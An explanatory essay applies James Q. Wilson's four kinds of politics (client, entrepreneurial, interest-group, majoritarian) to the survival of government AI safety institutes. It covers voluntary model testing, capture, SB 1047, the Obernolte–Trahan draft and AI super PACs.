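# James Q. Wilson's four kinds of politics and the survival of AI safety institutes

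## What AI safety institutes do, and Wilson's four kinds of politics

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It usually has no power to license or punish the companies that build the models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, under Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden. Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and others followed. Sunak and Biden have since left office, and their successors' governments now oversee the two institutes.

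James Q. Wilson (1931–2012), an American political scientist, offered a way to think about what happens to agencies in that position. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, and argued that each of the four combinations produces its own kind of politics. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of which kind surrounds AI safety institutes, or what it implies for their future, so any answer is an inference from Wilson's theory and the public facts about the institutes, unchecked by other scholars.

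### Testing without the power to forbid

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) defines the first wave as the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three are technical bodies inside government that deal only with the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Their main work is safety evaluation, in which staff give a model a range of tasks to find out how it behaves and whether it could help someone mount a cyber attack or misuse chemistry or biology. The institutes also research testing and AI safety more broadly, write guidelines and protocols for industry, and bring governments, companies and scientists together.

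Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, tests leading models before and after their launch. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department and has changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of tests), through a partnership with CAISSI. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

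An institute that finds something alarming in a model generally cannot stop its release. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, explained that the British institute intended its results as early warnings, not as a stamp of "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers still decided whether to release their models. American testing is voluntary too. Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in June 2026, sets up a process in which participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The criteria for choosing those models are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets them and decides which models meet them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House finished a voluntary testing framework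 in August but had not released the text as of September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Office belongs to the same international network as the institutes, but it is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission says the Office prefers to talk with companies and treats these powers as a fallback. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission can make the promises a company offers in those talks legally binding.

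This difference matters a great deal in Wilson's scheme, because a binding power imposes costs on the companies it regulates. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) has good reason to fight an agency that could fine it 3% of its turnover. A developer that lends a model for voluntary testing gives up some staff time and risks an awkward finding, but it can stop cooperating if the arrangement becomes too burdensome. The AI Office is therefore a poor guide to the politics of the other institutes, even though governments often list them together.

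### Capture, and Wilson's doubts about it

Critics worry that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality, according to IAPS's summary of the report by Araujo and colleagues. This danger is usually called capture, which means that a regulator comes to serve the interests it was set up to restrain.

Regulatory capture was already a popular idea when Wilson took it up. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* traces it to political scientists of the 1950s, and says historians on the left and economists on the right later developed harsher versions. Wilson thought the theory was misguided, at least as a general account. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on *The Politics of Regulation*, in the late 1970s he sent some of his students to study how agencies set goals, settled conflicts and enforced policy. The resulting book, published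 in 1980, has chapters on nine regulatory programmes, including airlines, drugs, workplace safety and the environment.

John DiIulio, a student of Wilson's and later his co-author, recalls in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* that Wilson read the case studies as evidence against the view that special interests were bound to capture regulators. Wilson did not replace that view with another universal explanation. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) quotes him as writing that a single-explanation theory of regulatory politics is "about as helpful as a single explanation ...".

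The book is better evidence that agencies vary than of how common any one type is. Its nine cases are enough to refute a claim about all regulators but not to show how often capture happens, and Wilson admitted that he had chosen the agencies "by no particular plan".

Capture is also harder to prove than the popularity of the idea suggests. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 volume that Wallach reviews, count regulation as captured only if the industry's own intent and action repeatedly turn it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. They concede that probably no case passes this test without controversy, but they think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest. Congress created that board in 1938 to oversee American airlines, and for decades it kept new carriers out and opposed lower fares. Yet Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*,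 a teaching chapter on interest groups, notes that from the beginning, Congress meant the board to shelter the airlines. If so, the board was doing its job and had not been captured.

In another chapter of the volume, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer looked at mine safety, where critics had blamed weak enforcement on capture. They proposed instead that the agency had eased off because voters had elected a government friendlier to business. An AI safety institute that softens after a change of government might also be responding to the election. Even if developers are pleased with the result, that does not show that they caused it.

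### The four combinations

Wilson's alternative begins with how costs and benefits are distributed. Each can be concentrated, falling heavily on a few identifiable parties, or diffuse, falling lightly on very many, which gives four combinations. The examples here come from Cameron.

| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: workplace safety rules | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes |
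| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: price supports for sugar | Majoritarian politics: the creation of Social Security |

Sugar supports raise the price of sugar slightly for every American consumer and bring large sums to a handful of growers. The growers lobby constantly, while most consumers never notice. This is client politics, in which an organised beneficiary faces almost no opposition. Workplace safety rules set unions, whose members gain, against employers, who pay. Both sides have staff, money and allies in the legislature, so policy tends to follow the balance of strength between them.

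Closing a tax loophole takes a valuable privilege from a few firms and gives everybody else a benefit too small to notice. The firms resist, and hardly anyone campaigns for the change. Such a measure usually needs a policy entrepreneur, someone who mobilises support on behalf of people who are not organised, so Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics. By contrast, when Social Security, the American public pension, began in 1935, neither its supporters nor its opponents had much organisation. Cameron tentatively suggests that it passed because of large Democratic majorities and the Depression.

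The same programme can move from one cell of Wilson's table to another. Cutting Social Security today would impose concentrated costs on pensioners, who are now among the best-organised groups in American politics, to benefit younger workers, who are not organised on the issue. Although creating the programme was majoritarian politics, cutting it would therefore be entrepreneurial politics, with the reformers now in the weak position. An institute's place in the table may likewise depend on whether the proposal is to found, strengthen or close it.

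Scholars have raised two relevant objections to the scheme. Cameron sorts by whether groups are organised, and drops Wilson's distinction between concentrated and diffuse because politics helps to decide who bears the costs. For example, a lobby that wins an exemption changes the distribution that was supposed to explain its victory. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whose review DeLong cites, asked what happens when, as is common, nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. AI risk fits this description, because the main benefit of an institute may be preventing a disaster, and people disagree widely about how likely the disaster was. Wilson's rules for measuring costs and benefits resolve only part of this difficulty.

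### Why the few organise and the many do not

The table's predictions depend largely on large groups defending their interests less readily than small ones. The economist Mancur Olson explained why they do in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). As the Rockefeller Institute's *Campaign Contribution Limits* (1999) puts it, he asked why anyone would voluntarily support an organisation that seeks a collective good, meaning one that also reaches people who gave nothing. A person can leave the work to others and still enjoy the result, which economists call free riding. If enough people do this, the work does not get done.

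In an example from OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, a rule against air pollution would cost ten companies $8 million each and bring an average benefit of $10 to each of the 340 million people in the United States. The total benefit, about $3.4 billion, is more than forty times the total cost of $80 million. For one of the companies, spending $400,000 on lobbying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of defeating the rule by more than five percentage points. A citizen who spends an hour worth $20 supporting the rule ends up worse off even if that hour decides the outcome, and would receive the same $10 without helping if the rule passed anyway.

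The ten companies can free ride on each other too, but each bears a tenth of the whole cost, and the group is small enough to see easily who has not contributed. E. E. Schattschneider noticed the resulting imbalance decades before Olson, in a study of American tariffs that Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* quotes. He wrote that the interests for and against a tariff were in theory about equal, yet very little opposition reached Congress.

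Olson's argument, taken strictly, can't explain why people join campaigns that bring them no material gain. Wilson made this complaint in *Political Organizations* (1973). According to Wikisum's student notes on the book, he thought that Olson had identified a real problem but underpredicted how much people take part. Wilson's account of regulation allows for such campaigns. In his 1975 essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, a policy entrepreneur appeals to an unorganised majority against an industry that feels threatened, and normally fails without a crisis, a scandal, an unusually large majority, a vigorous president or the support of the press. (The essay calls this majoritarian politics; in 1980 Wilson renamed it entrepreneurial politics and gave "majoritarian" its present meaning.) These conditions don't last, so an agency created because of them has to find other support.

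### Two senses of survival

Organisational survival means that a body continues to exist, even under a new name, while survival of purpose means that it keeps doing the task it was founded for. Either can occur without the other.

Wilson gives the example of the US Pension Office, which began in 1833. After the Civil War it paid pensions to Union veterans with disabilities from their military service, and to the widows of men who had died because of that service. Veterans organised and pressed for more generous terms, and in 1890 Congress dropped the requirement that the disability come from service. A year later the head of the office called it the largest executive bureau in the world. The office had done extremely well as an organisation, but its original purpose, compensation for the injuries of war, had become a small part of a general benefit for a powerful group of voters.

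A task can also continue after its agency closes, or move to another agency while the first stays open. Under Executive Order 14409, for instance, national security agencies use a classified process to assess the cyber capabilities of frontier models. If the American institute closed, some government testing could continue, though outsiders would have little way to judge how well it was done.

The two senses of survival require different evidence. Budgets, staff and legal status show whether an institute exists. Whether it still serves its purpose depends on what it tests, whether it can report bad news, and whether anyone acts on its findings. In November 2026 the American institute still had an allocation of $10 million a year, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.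 It would count as a surviving agency, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether it still serves its purpose, because it could still be testing in private.

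## How to work out who pays and who benefits

Placing an agency in Wilson's table is harder than it looks, because the same agency can seem like a burden on an industry or a favour to it, depending largely on which of its activities one examines and what one compares them with. A workable procedure, drawn from Wilson's definitions and his critics' repairs, has four steps. The analyst first names the exact decision, such as a bill to make testing compulsory, and then fixes the baseline, the state of affairs against which to measure gains and losses. The third step is to list the costs and benefits as each party perceives them, including intangible ones such as prestige and access to officials. The last is to judge how concentrated each of them is.

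Political scientists came to see the need for these precautions by trying to classify policies without them.

### Lowi's types of policy

The American political scientist Theodore Lowi began this line of work in 1964 with a review essay, *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory*. He argued that policies also determine politics, although people usually think of policies as the result of politics. Kellow (2015) sets out the reasoning in a draft conference paper, *From Policy Typologies to Policy Feedback*. How people deal with each other depends on what they expect to get, and in politics those expectations depend on what government hands out or imposes. Each type of policy should therefore have its own type of politics.

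Lowi's main example was the tariff. In 1930 Congress protected so many industries that opponents never organised, as Schattschneider had described. By 1962, when Congress passed the Trade Expansion Act, organised groups were openly fighting over tariffs. Lowi concluded that the tariff had become a different type of policy.

Theodore Lowi eventually sorted policies into four types by how government coerces people. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains them. Distributive policies, such as grants and subsidies, reward people case by case. Regulatory policies punish individuals who break a rule, such as a ban on fraudulent advertising. Redistributive policies, such as taxes and interest rates, change the conditions in which people make choices, without an official having to judge any one person's conduct. Constituent policies set up or rearrange government bodies.

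Lowi added the constituent type last, and it fits awkwardly with the others. In his scheme, founding an AI safety institute and founding the EU's AI Office would both be constituent policies, although only the AI Office can impose fines. Kellow objects more generally that creating an agency doesn't belong on the same list as the things agencies do, since a new agency may go on to regulate, redistribute or hand out benefits.

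Wilson criticised the scheme in the final chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973). One of his objections was that many policies fit several types at once. Greenberg, Miller and colleagues quote his examples in *Developing Public Policy Theory* (1977). A law against discrimination in hotels and restaurants regulates those businesses, but it also redistributes access to them from one social group to another. Urban renewal regulates land, redistributes housing and distributes contracts to builders.

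Wilson also thought some of Lowi's predictions were wrong. Lowi expected regulation to produce bargaining among organised groups, as it does when unions and employers argue over what counts as an unfair labour practice. But in the 1960s Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised businesses.

Others who tried to use Lowi's types had similar trouble. *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'* is favourable to the idea but reports that a fair amount of time spent classifying policies never settled where one type ended and the next began. It adds that the agencies of most interest, especially the older ones, always seemed to administer several types of policy. This is a good reason to classify each decision separately rather than give a whole agency one label. An institute might test models for willing companies, advise on export controls and draft standards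 that later become compulsory, and each of these has its own winners and losers.

### Wilson's scheme in 1973, 1974 and 1980

Wilson kept Lowi's idea that the substance of a policy shapes its politics, but he replaced Lowi's four types with a simpler test. Gustavsson reports that the 1973 version sorts policies by whether the people who bear the costs or enjoy the benefits see them as widely distributed or narrowly concentrated. General taxes and rising crime are widely distributed costs. A fee on one industry and a motorway that destroys a particular community are concentrated costs. Concentrated benefits include a subsidy for one product, a licence to run a television station, and prestige.

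Wilson said that it makes no difference whether a cost or benefit is tangible. This matters for voluntary programmes, where a company may receive no money but still gain a reputation for responsibility or direct access to officials. He also said that a widely distributed benefit need not be a collective good. For example, he counted social security as a widely distributed benefit, even though a government can withhold a pension from any individual. Kellow describes Wilson's categories as a contrast between public and private goods, which is close to Olson's theory but narrower than what Wilson wrote.

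In 1974 Wilson applied the scheme to the regulation of business and predicted what each combination would produce. Where both costs and benefits are concentrated, the result resembles a charter that defines the rights of two opposing sides. Neither side can dominate it for good, so both keep recruiting allies, going to court and trying to renegotiate. Where only the benefits are concentrated, the result tends towards monopoly. The favoured firms try to keep out newcomers and limit price competition, and they avoid publicity in case the people who pay begin to organise. If controversy breaks out, they defend the arrangement as a way to ensure safety or prevent fraud.

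Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits produce what Gustavsson calls issues. Legislators gain by drawing attention to an evil, preferably one with a recognisable villain or victim. They have little reason to compromise, because a compromise would weaken the moral appeal that won them support. Wilson warned that this process shapes the remedy as much as any analysis of the problem does. He left out the combination in which costs and benefits are both diffuse, because it involves little conflict between interests. Gustavsson added it and called it insurance.

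The 1980 book supplied the names that scholars now use, from client politics to majoritarian politics, and set them beside the nine case studies. It also gave more attention to the agencies themselves. *Interest Groups and Theories of Power in America* (1987) finds in the book a model with three parties: organised producers, the organised groups that challenge them, and officials who act with some independence of both. The article argues that this model is better than Lowi's theory, which it associates with special interests capturing policy, but still needs development. Adding the officials is important for forecasts about an agency. In the 1974 version, an agency mostly reflects the pressures on it, but officials with some independence can also try to change those pressures, for example by finding new supporters.

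### New policies and amendments

Wilson also changed Lowi's theory by separating the adoption of a new policy from the amendment of an existing one. The most important new policies bring into public life something people had regarded as private. According to Gustavsson, Wilson thought that organised groups could rarely achieve this by themselves, and that it took dramatic events, exceptional leadership, a new political elite, or ideas that had built up through the mass media. This helps explain the car safety laws. Businesses strong enough to win an ordinary dispute over the details of a rule lost when opinion about the whole subject changed.

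Once government has acquired a power, most people soon stop questioning whether it should have it, though they may still argue about whether the power works. The politics of an amendment then depends on how far the original decision settled that question of principle, and on who would gain or lose from the change. So the coalition that founds an agency is a poor guide to the one that will decide its budget five years later. If the founding didn't settle the principle, an amendment can reopen the original argument.

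A Stanford course slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, puts this as a practical question: if government adopts the proposal, how will the distribution of costs and benefits change? To answer it, a researcher needs to know which proposal is meant and at what point in time. Greenberg and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a dispute over a claim to public land in Alaska. One official accepted the claim, another investigated and advised against it, the Secretary of the Interior overruled him, and President Taft backed the Secretary. Congress then changed the law for future sales without resolving the case, which a federal court decided years later. A researcher could treat several of these decisions as "the policy", and the choice would affect how many participants and how much conflict they found.

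### Whose costs, and how concentrated?

Greenberg and his co-authors found that theories of policy often rely on perceptions without specifying whose. When the US government proposed Medicare, it planned to tax workers to fund health insurance for older people. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, presented the plan as government control of medicine. This persuaded some people but far from everyone, so there was no shared perception to use in classifying the proposal.

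Wilson's definition solves part of this problem by using each group's own view of what it gains and loses. Doctors who expect to lose their independence belong on the list of those who lose, even if workers and pensioners think the fear is absurd. The groups don't have to agree, but the analyst has to keep their views separate. *What Forms of Redistribution Do Americans Want?* (Zacher 2024) adds survey evidence that people's support for a policy's benefits depends on which groups would bear its costs. Information about who pays can therefore change how people see a policy even if its benefits stay the same.

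The list should include whoever finances the programme. The Chicago Transit Authority once asked the state of Illinois for a subsidy. According to Greenberg and colleagues, the proposal failed largely because of a dispute over who would pay for it, even though it looked like an ordinary handout.

It also helps to label costs and benefits separately. In another case, engineers proposed to route a motorway through a black neighbourhood. The whole region would benefit from better transport, while families in the neighbourhood lost their homes. In Wilson's scheme, the project plainly has diffuse benefits and concentrated costs, but it does not fit well into a scheme that requires one label for the whole policy.

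Gustavsson defines a cost as more concentrated when the people who bear it are fewer and easier to distinguish. Those two traits usually go together, but pensioners are numerous and easy to identify, while the people who will suffer a rare side effect of a drug are few and can't be identified in advance. Gustavsson leaves such mixed cases open until an actual example requires a decision. Being identifiable probably matters more for forecasting who will lobby, since people can't organise around an interest they don't know they have.

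### An invented example

Suppose a country has no safety test for AI models and its legislature proposes a compulsory one. The test would cost each of five developers $20 million a year and would be worth $1 a year to each of the country's 300 million people. The benefits total $300 million a year and the developers' costs total $100 million, so the proposal looks worthwhile.

Each developer nevertheless has $20 million at stake, while each citizen stands to gain $1, or three minutes' pay at $20 an hour. If the developers spent 1% of their expected costs on lobbying, or $1 million in total, supporters could match them only if one citizen in 300 gave up their whole dollar. Government tends to provide too little of the benefit in such cases, according to *No Free Lunch*, an economics textbook. This is entrepreneurial politics, and the test will probably fail unless somebody takes up the public's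 cause.

Now suppose the test is voluntary. Each developer spends $1 million a year on it and receives $5 million worth of access to officials and credibility with customers. Suppose also that the test catches fewer problems, because developers choose what to submit, and is worth only five cents to each citizen. If the government spends $30 million a year to run either version, each citizen pays ten cents in tax.

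| | Compulsory test | Voluntary test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each developer | $20 million | $1 million |
| Benefit to each developer | None | $5 million |
| **Net effect on five developers** | **−$100 million** | **+$20 million** |
| Safety benefit to each citizen | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Tax paid by each citizen | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| **Net effect on 300 million citizens** | **+$270 million** | **−$15 million** |
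| **Total** | **+$170 million** | **+$5 million** |
| Kind of politics | Entrepreneurial | Client |

The developers now gain $4 million each, and the public loses five cents a head, which hardly anyone will notice. The policy has moved to client politics, and its net gain to the country has fallen from $170 million with the compulsory test to $5 million with the voluntary one. The developers support the voluntary test, whereas the compulsory one meets determined resistance.

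The five-cent figure is the most open to dispute. If the voluntary test were worth 50 cents to each citizen, the public would also benefit overall, and the case would fit Wilson's table less neatly because the benefits would be both concentrated and diffuse. The prediction about lobbying would hardly change, because the developers would still be the only people with much reason to lobby, and they would still be in favour.

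Suppose one developer already runs tests similar to those the proposal would require, so complying would cost it $2 million and its rivals $20 million. That developer might welcome a rule that burdens its competitors. The proposal would then divide the industry and start to resemble interest-group politics. An analyst should check whether firms want the same thing before adding up their costs.

### When nobody knows the numbers

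The example supplies figures that real legislatures seldom have. This was Schuck's objection, and DeLong considers it crucial.

Uncertainty about the size of a benefit need not change how Wilson's scheme classifies a policy. Suppose the $1 in the example stands for a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of preventing a disaster that would cost every citizen $1,000. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred will value the test at $10 a head, or $3 billion in all. Someone who puts it at one in 100,000 will value the test at a cent a head, or $3 million, and will think it a waste of money. But on all three estimates the benefit is diffuse and the developers face the same $20 million bill, so Wilson's scheme predicts the same politics.

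Uncertainty about who will gain or lose is more serious. Greenberg and colleagues describe what happened when Florida considered ending its control of milk prices. At first, consumers could expect to benefit from competition, and the three largest dairies would lose money. But the independent distributors might go out of business, leaving the large dairies with more of the market and consumers no better off than before. The winners and losers over one year could easily be reversed over ten.

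Voluntary AI testing could have the same ambiguity. A developer might see it as an easy way to gain credibility, or as the first step towards a compulsory test. It is sensible to classify the testing both ways, state the expectation behind each classification, and look for evidence of which expectation developers hold. People act on what they expect, so a classification based on their expectations can predict their behaviour even if those expectations turn out to be wrong.

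The people who benefit from prevention may also be impossible to identify. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who are badly organised partly because they don't yet know who they are. The same chapter gives the hypothetical example of a destructive asteroid strike, which would transform the politics of asteroid defence overnight because activists could easily organise and politicians would rush to accommodate them. A classification that depends on no disaster having happened therefore has to be redone after one.

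### Compared with what?

Sverker Gustavsson, a Swedish political scientist, objected that Wilson had not settled whether to measure costs and benefits from the existing situation or from one in which government does nothing. The choice can reverse who pays and who benefits. In Gustavsson's example, Swedish income tax, steep rates take from a few people and give to many when compared with having no income tax. But if the dispute is over cutting the marginal rate for one income bracket from 65% to 60%, the politicians involved would see the cut as benefiting a few at the majority's expense.

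Wilson's distinction between new policies and amendments partly meets the objection. Gustavsson thought it didn't go far enough, because in a country where government already intervenes almost everywhere, whether a policy looks new or old depends on how far back you start. He proposed measuring the marginal change from the existing balance and treating the character of the policy as a whole as a separate question.

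This works well if everyone agrees on what the status quo is. Greenberg and colleagues describe a disagreement about this over an American plan for a nuclear-powered aircraft. Congress had provided $75 million for a small development programme. The Air Force regarded the money as a commitment to build the aircraft, so refusing to expand the programme would change the status quo. The congressional committees saw a limited project, so keeping it limited would change nothing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that Congress's view might be the sound one to adopt, since Congress was the body that had to change its mind, but they insist that the researcher must choose in advance and have a theoretical reason for the choice.

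In the invented example, the baseline affects both the size of the stakes and which of Wilson's categories the law falls into. Compared with no test at all, a compulsory test costs each developer $20 million. If the voluntary scheme already exists, the same law costs each developer $24 million, because it also removes a net benefit of $4 million. A voluntary scheme can therefore increase resistance to a compulsory one.

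Gustavsson also objected that if the scheme classifies only changes in policy, it seems not to cover the many policies that simply continue. He proposed thinking of every policy in terms of real or potential change. For an existing agency, the obvious potential change is closure. Closing the voluntary programme would cost each developer $4 million a year and save each citizen a net five cents, so the developers would defend the programme and hardly anyone would campaign for closure. Closing the compulsory programme would save each developer $20 million and cost each citizen 90 cents. The developers would press for closure and the public would have little reason to organise against it, so on these figures the programme that does more good is easier to abolish.

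### Avoiding a circular argument

If we infer which groups had the most at stake from who lobbied, and then explain the lobbying by those stakes, our explanation can never fail, because our evidence for the cause is the effect itself. Lowi had a similar problem with one of his two original dimensions, how likely government was to use coercion. Kellow reports that Lowi eventually decided it "encouraged circular reasoning".

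Greenberg and colleagues show how easily a prediction can turn into an explanation after the fact. The political scientist Edward Banfield had argued that the more people can block a proposal, the less likely it is to succeed. In one case study, a builder wanted to put up metal houses in a lower-middle-class neighbourhood. He seemed at first to need two or three official approvals, and residents of such areas didn't usually organise. These residents did, and soon the mayor, a substantial number of aldermen, the city's lawyer, the state board of health and the opposition candidate for mayor all had a say. The builder's defeat fits Banfield's theory, but nobody could have counted the people with a veto until the fight was under way.

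Analysts can avoid circular reasoning by estimating costs from evidence that doesn't depend on lobbying, such as the text of a bill, the staff hours a test requires and the price of a delayed launch. They need to write the estimate down before they look at the lobbying. Perceived costs are harder to estimate this way, because a company's lobbying is itself evidence of how it sees its costs. What the company tells its investors may be a better guide, since it has less reason to exaggerate the burden to them. If developers with high estimated costs don't resist, the theory has failed in that case, and an analyst who inferred the costs from lobbying would miss the failure.

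The problem goes deeper, because politics helps to decide who pays. Cameron's chapter describes how people exploit this. The American tax reform of 1986 lowered marginal rates, which created powerful beneficiaries to offset the firms that were losing their loopholes. In the invented example, developers who feared the compulsory test would be wise to propose the voluntary one themselves. Their lobbying would then have caused the shift to client politics, and it would be a mistake to treat that shift as the original cause of their influence.

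One can handle changes in who pays and who benefits by dating each classification and treating every redesign as a new decision. Greenberg and his colleagues warned that constant reclassification under Lowi's types makes comparison impracticable, but they were trying to test theories on dozens of cases, and the task is more manageable with a handful of institutes. Sorting by organisation, as Cameron does, describes the existing balance of power well. It is less useful for predicting which groups will organise next, and a forecast about a young agency depends on that prediction.

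Even a careful classification explains only part of what an agency does, because Wilson's warning against single explanations applies to his own table too. DeLong notes that Wilson gave ideas an important role alongside material interests. Wilson thought that when agency executives had a choice, what they had learned at college ten or twenty years earlier strongly influenced their decisions. Two institutes with the same pattern of costs and benefits could therefore behave quite differently if computer security specialists ran one and economists ran the other.

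## Which kind of politics fits AI safety institutes

Each of Wilson's four kinds of politics describes part of an AI safety institute's work fairly well, but none fits all of it, because different people bear the burden of different tasks. Those tasks are measurement, standards work and gatekeeping. Measurement means testing a model and reporting the results to its developer or the government. Standards work means writing testing methods for others to use. Gatekeeping means holding developers to binding conditions, such as a test that a model must pass before release. Most institutes do only measurement and standards work, though legislators keep proposing binding rules of some kind.

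### Binding oversight and SB 1047

Gatekeeping comes closest to entrepreneurial politics, in which a few companies bear the burden and everyone benefits. In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which illustrates what that burden could be. Its safety requirements would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Those companies would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage to property.

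Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A company with $500 million in revenue that stayed in violation for a year could owe $365 million, or 73% of that revenue. Very few companies are large enough to face such penalties, while almost anybody could be a victim of the disaster.

California had already tried to regulate the same few companies in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, the bill would have required the largest of these companies to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. Wilson's theory predicts determined resistance to such a bill, and much of the industry did fight it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. Governor Gavin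 Newsom vetoed the bill.

Two details fit the theory less well. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first opposed the bill but then wrote to Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain. The bill would have burdened Anthropic as well as its rivals, so costs alone don't explain the letter. Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Newsom, warning about the bill's effect on California's innovation economy. AI Now treats this as politicians deferring to industry, but a legislator could sincerely worry about a weaker state economy, which would be a diffuse cost. Wilson would have predicted the veto, but that doesn't prove that pressure from the companies caused it.

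California, New York and Illinois have all adopted frontier safety laws in the roughly two years since the veto, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Wilson thought that measures of this type normally fail without a crisis or some other unusual help, so three successes in that time are surprising.

The later laws may have burdened the companies less. Trahan's office described them as setting standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, and a company can publish a document without delaying a product. Wilson's distinction between new policies and amendments suggests another explanation. SB 1047 raised the question of whether a state should oversee frontier models at all, so the sponsors of later bills did not have to start that debate from scratch. AI Now expected the opposite in 2025, because it thought the fight over SB 1047 had strengthened the claim that regulation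 conflicts with innovation.

These disputes are about legislation, and an institute that can't compel anyone should escape most of them. In the United States, however, voluntary tests have become harder to distinguish from compulsory ones. *The Flood*, Leicht's essay on the politics of AI safety, describes American policy in 2026 as "a licensing regime by executive fiat", harsh at times and lax once politicians lose interest. Executive Order 14409 makes early access for the government voluntary. But if a developer believes that refusing would lose it the goodwill of the White House, it will see the arrangement as a heavy cost, and Wilson's scheme is concerned with costs as people perceive them.

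### A service for willing developers

Client politics looks more plausible for voluntary testing. The American institute's allocation of $10 million a year is about three cents for each of the country's 340 million people, which is too little for anyone to organise over. The developers get free expert testing and can tell customers that the government has examined their models.

AI companies have been willing to work with the American institute. It signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In February 2025 Scale AI, whose business includes evaluating models, announced that it would evaluate them in partnership with the institute. This evidence does not establish AI Now's conclusion that industry had convinced the government to regulate in step with it and under its guidance. An agreement to test a model shows that the developer accepted the terms,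 but even a strict tester would need a similar agreement to get access to models.

Developers would benefit much more from passing an institute's tests if a pass gave them legal protection. AI Now describes another Californian bill, SB 813, that would have let companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to protect themselves from civil lawsuits.

Relief from state laws could be worth even more. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would preempt, or override, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. It would also strengthen and fund the American institute. The draft burdens developers more than no regulation would, but it might burden them less than separate laws in California, New York and Illinois. A developer that is indifferent to the institute's tests could still lobby for the institute in exchange for relief from state laws.

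The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, suspects a subtler kind of client politics. It applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", whose name comes from American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. In R Street's version, safety advocates sincerely ask for rules, and large developers go along because compliance burdens smaller firms more. The large firms are already politically organised, while the entrepreneurs who would have challenged them have no lobby because they haven't yet entered the market.

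R Street also describes competitive pressure that might well lead the large developers to welcome rules that slow their rivals. The technical lead has alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023.

The theory is coherent, but the evidence for it is limited. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although it had as much to gain as anyone from a rule that kept out challengers. The Obernolte–Trahan draft exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements, which protects the small firms that R Street worries about. A voluntary test puts no burden on a rival that declines to take it. That could change if customers or insurers began to require it, because a small company would then have to pay for the test or lose business.

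Client politics is also a doubtful fit because a client is supposed to defend its agency, and the American institute, still without a permanent leader, doesn't look like an agency with wealthy, committed supporters. The developers may have lobbied for it in private, or they may value the service but not enough to campaign for it. In the invented example, developers supported the voluntary test only because each gained $4 million a year from it. If the real gain is close to zero, developers may be satisfied with the institute's service but have little reason to lobby for it.

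Developers' general statements about regulation are a poor guide to how hard they would fight for an institute. Altman's company reversed its position within fifteen months. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by October 2026 leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Political donations are better evidence because they cost the donors money.

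### Two networks of money

Two networks of super PACs competed in the American midterm elections of 2026. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

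Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

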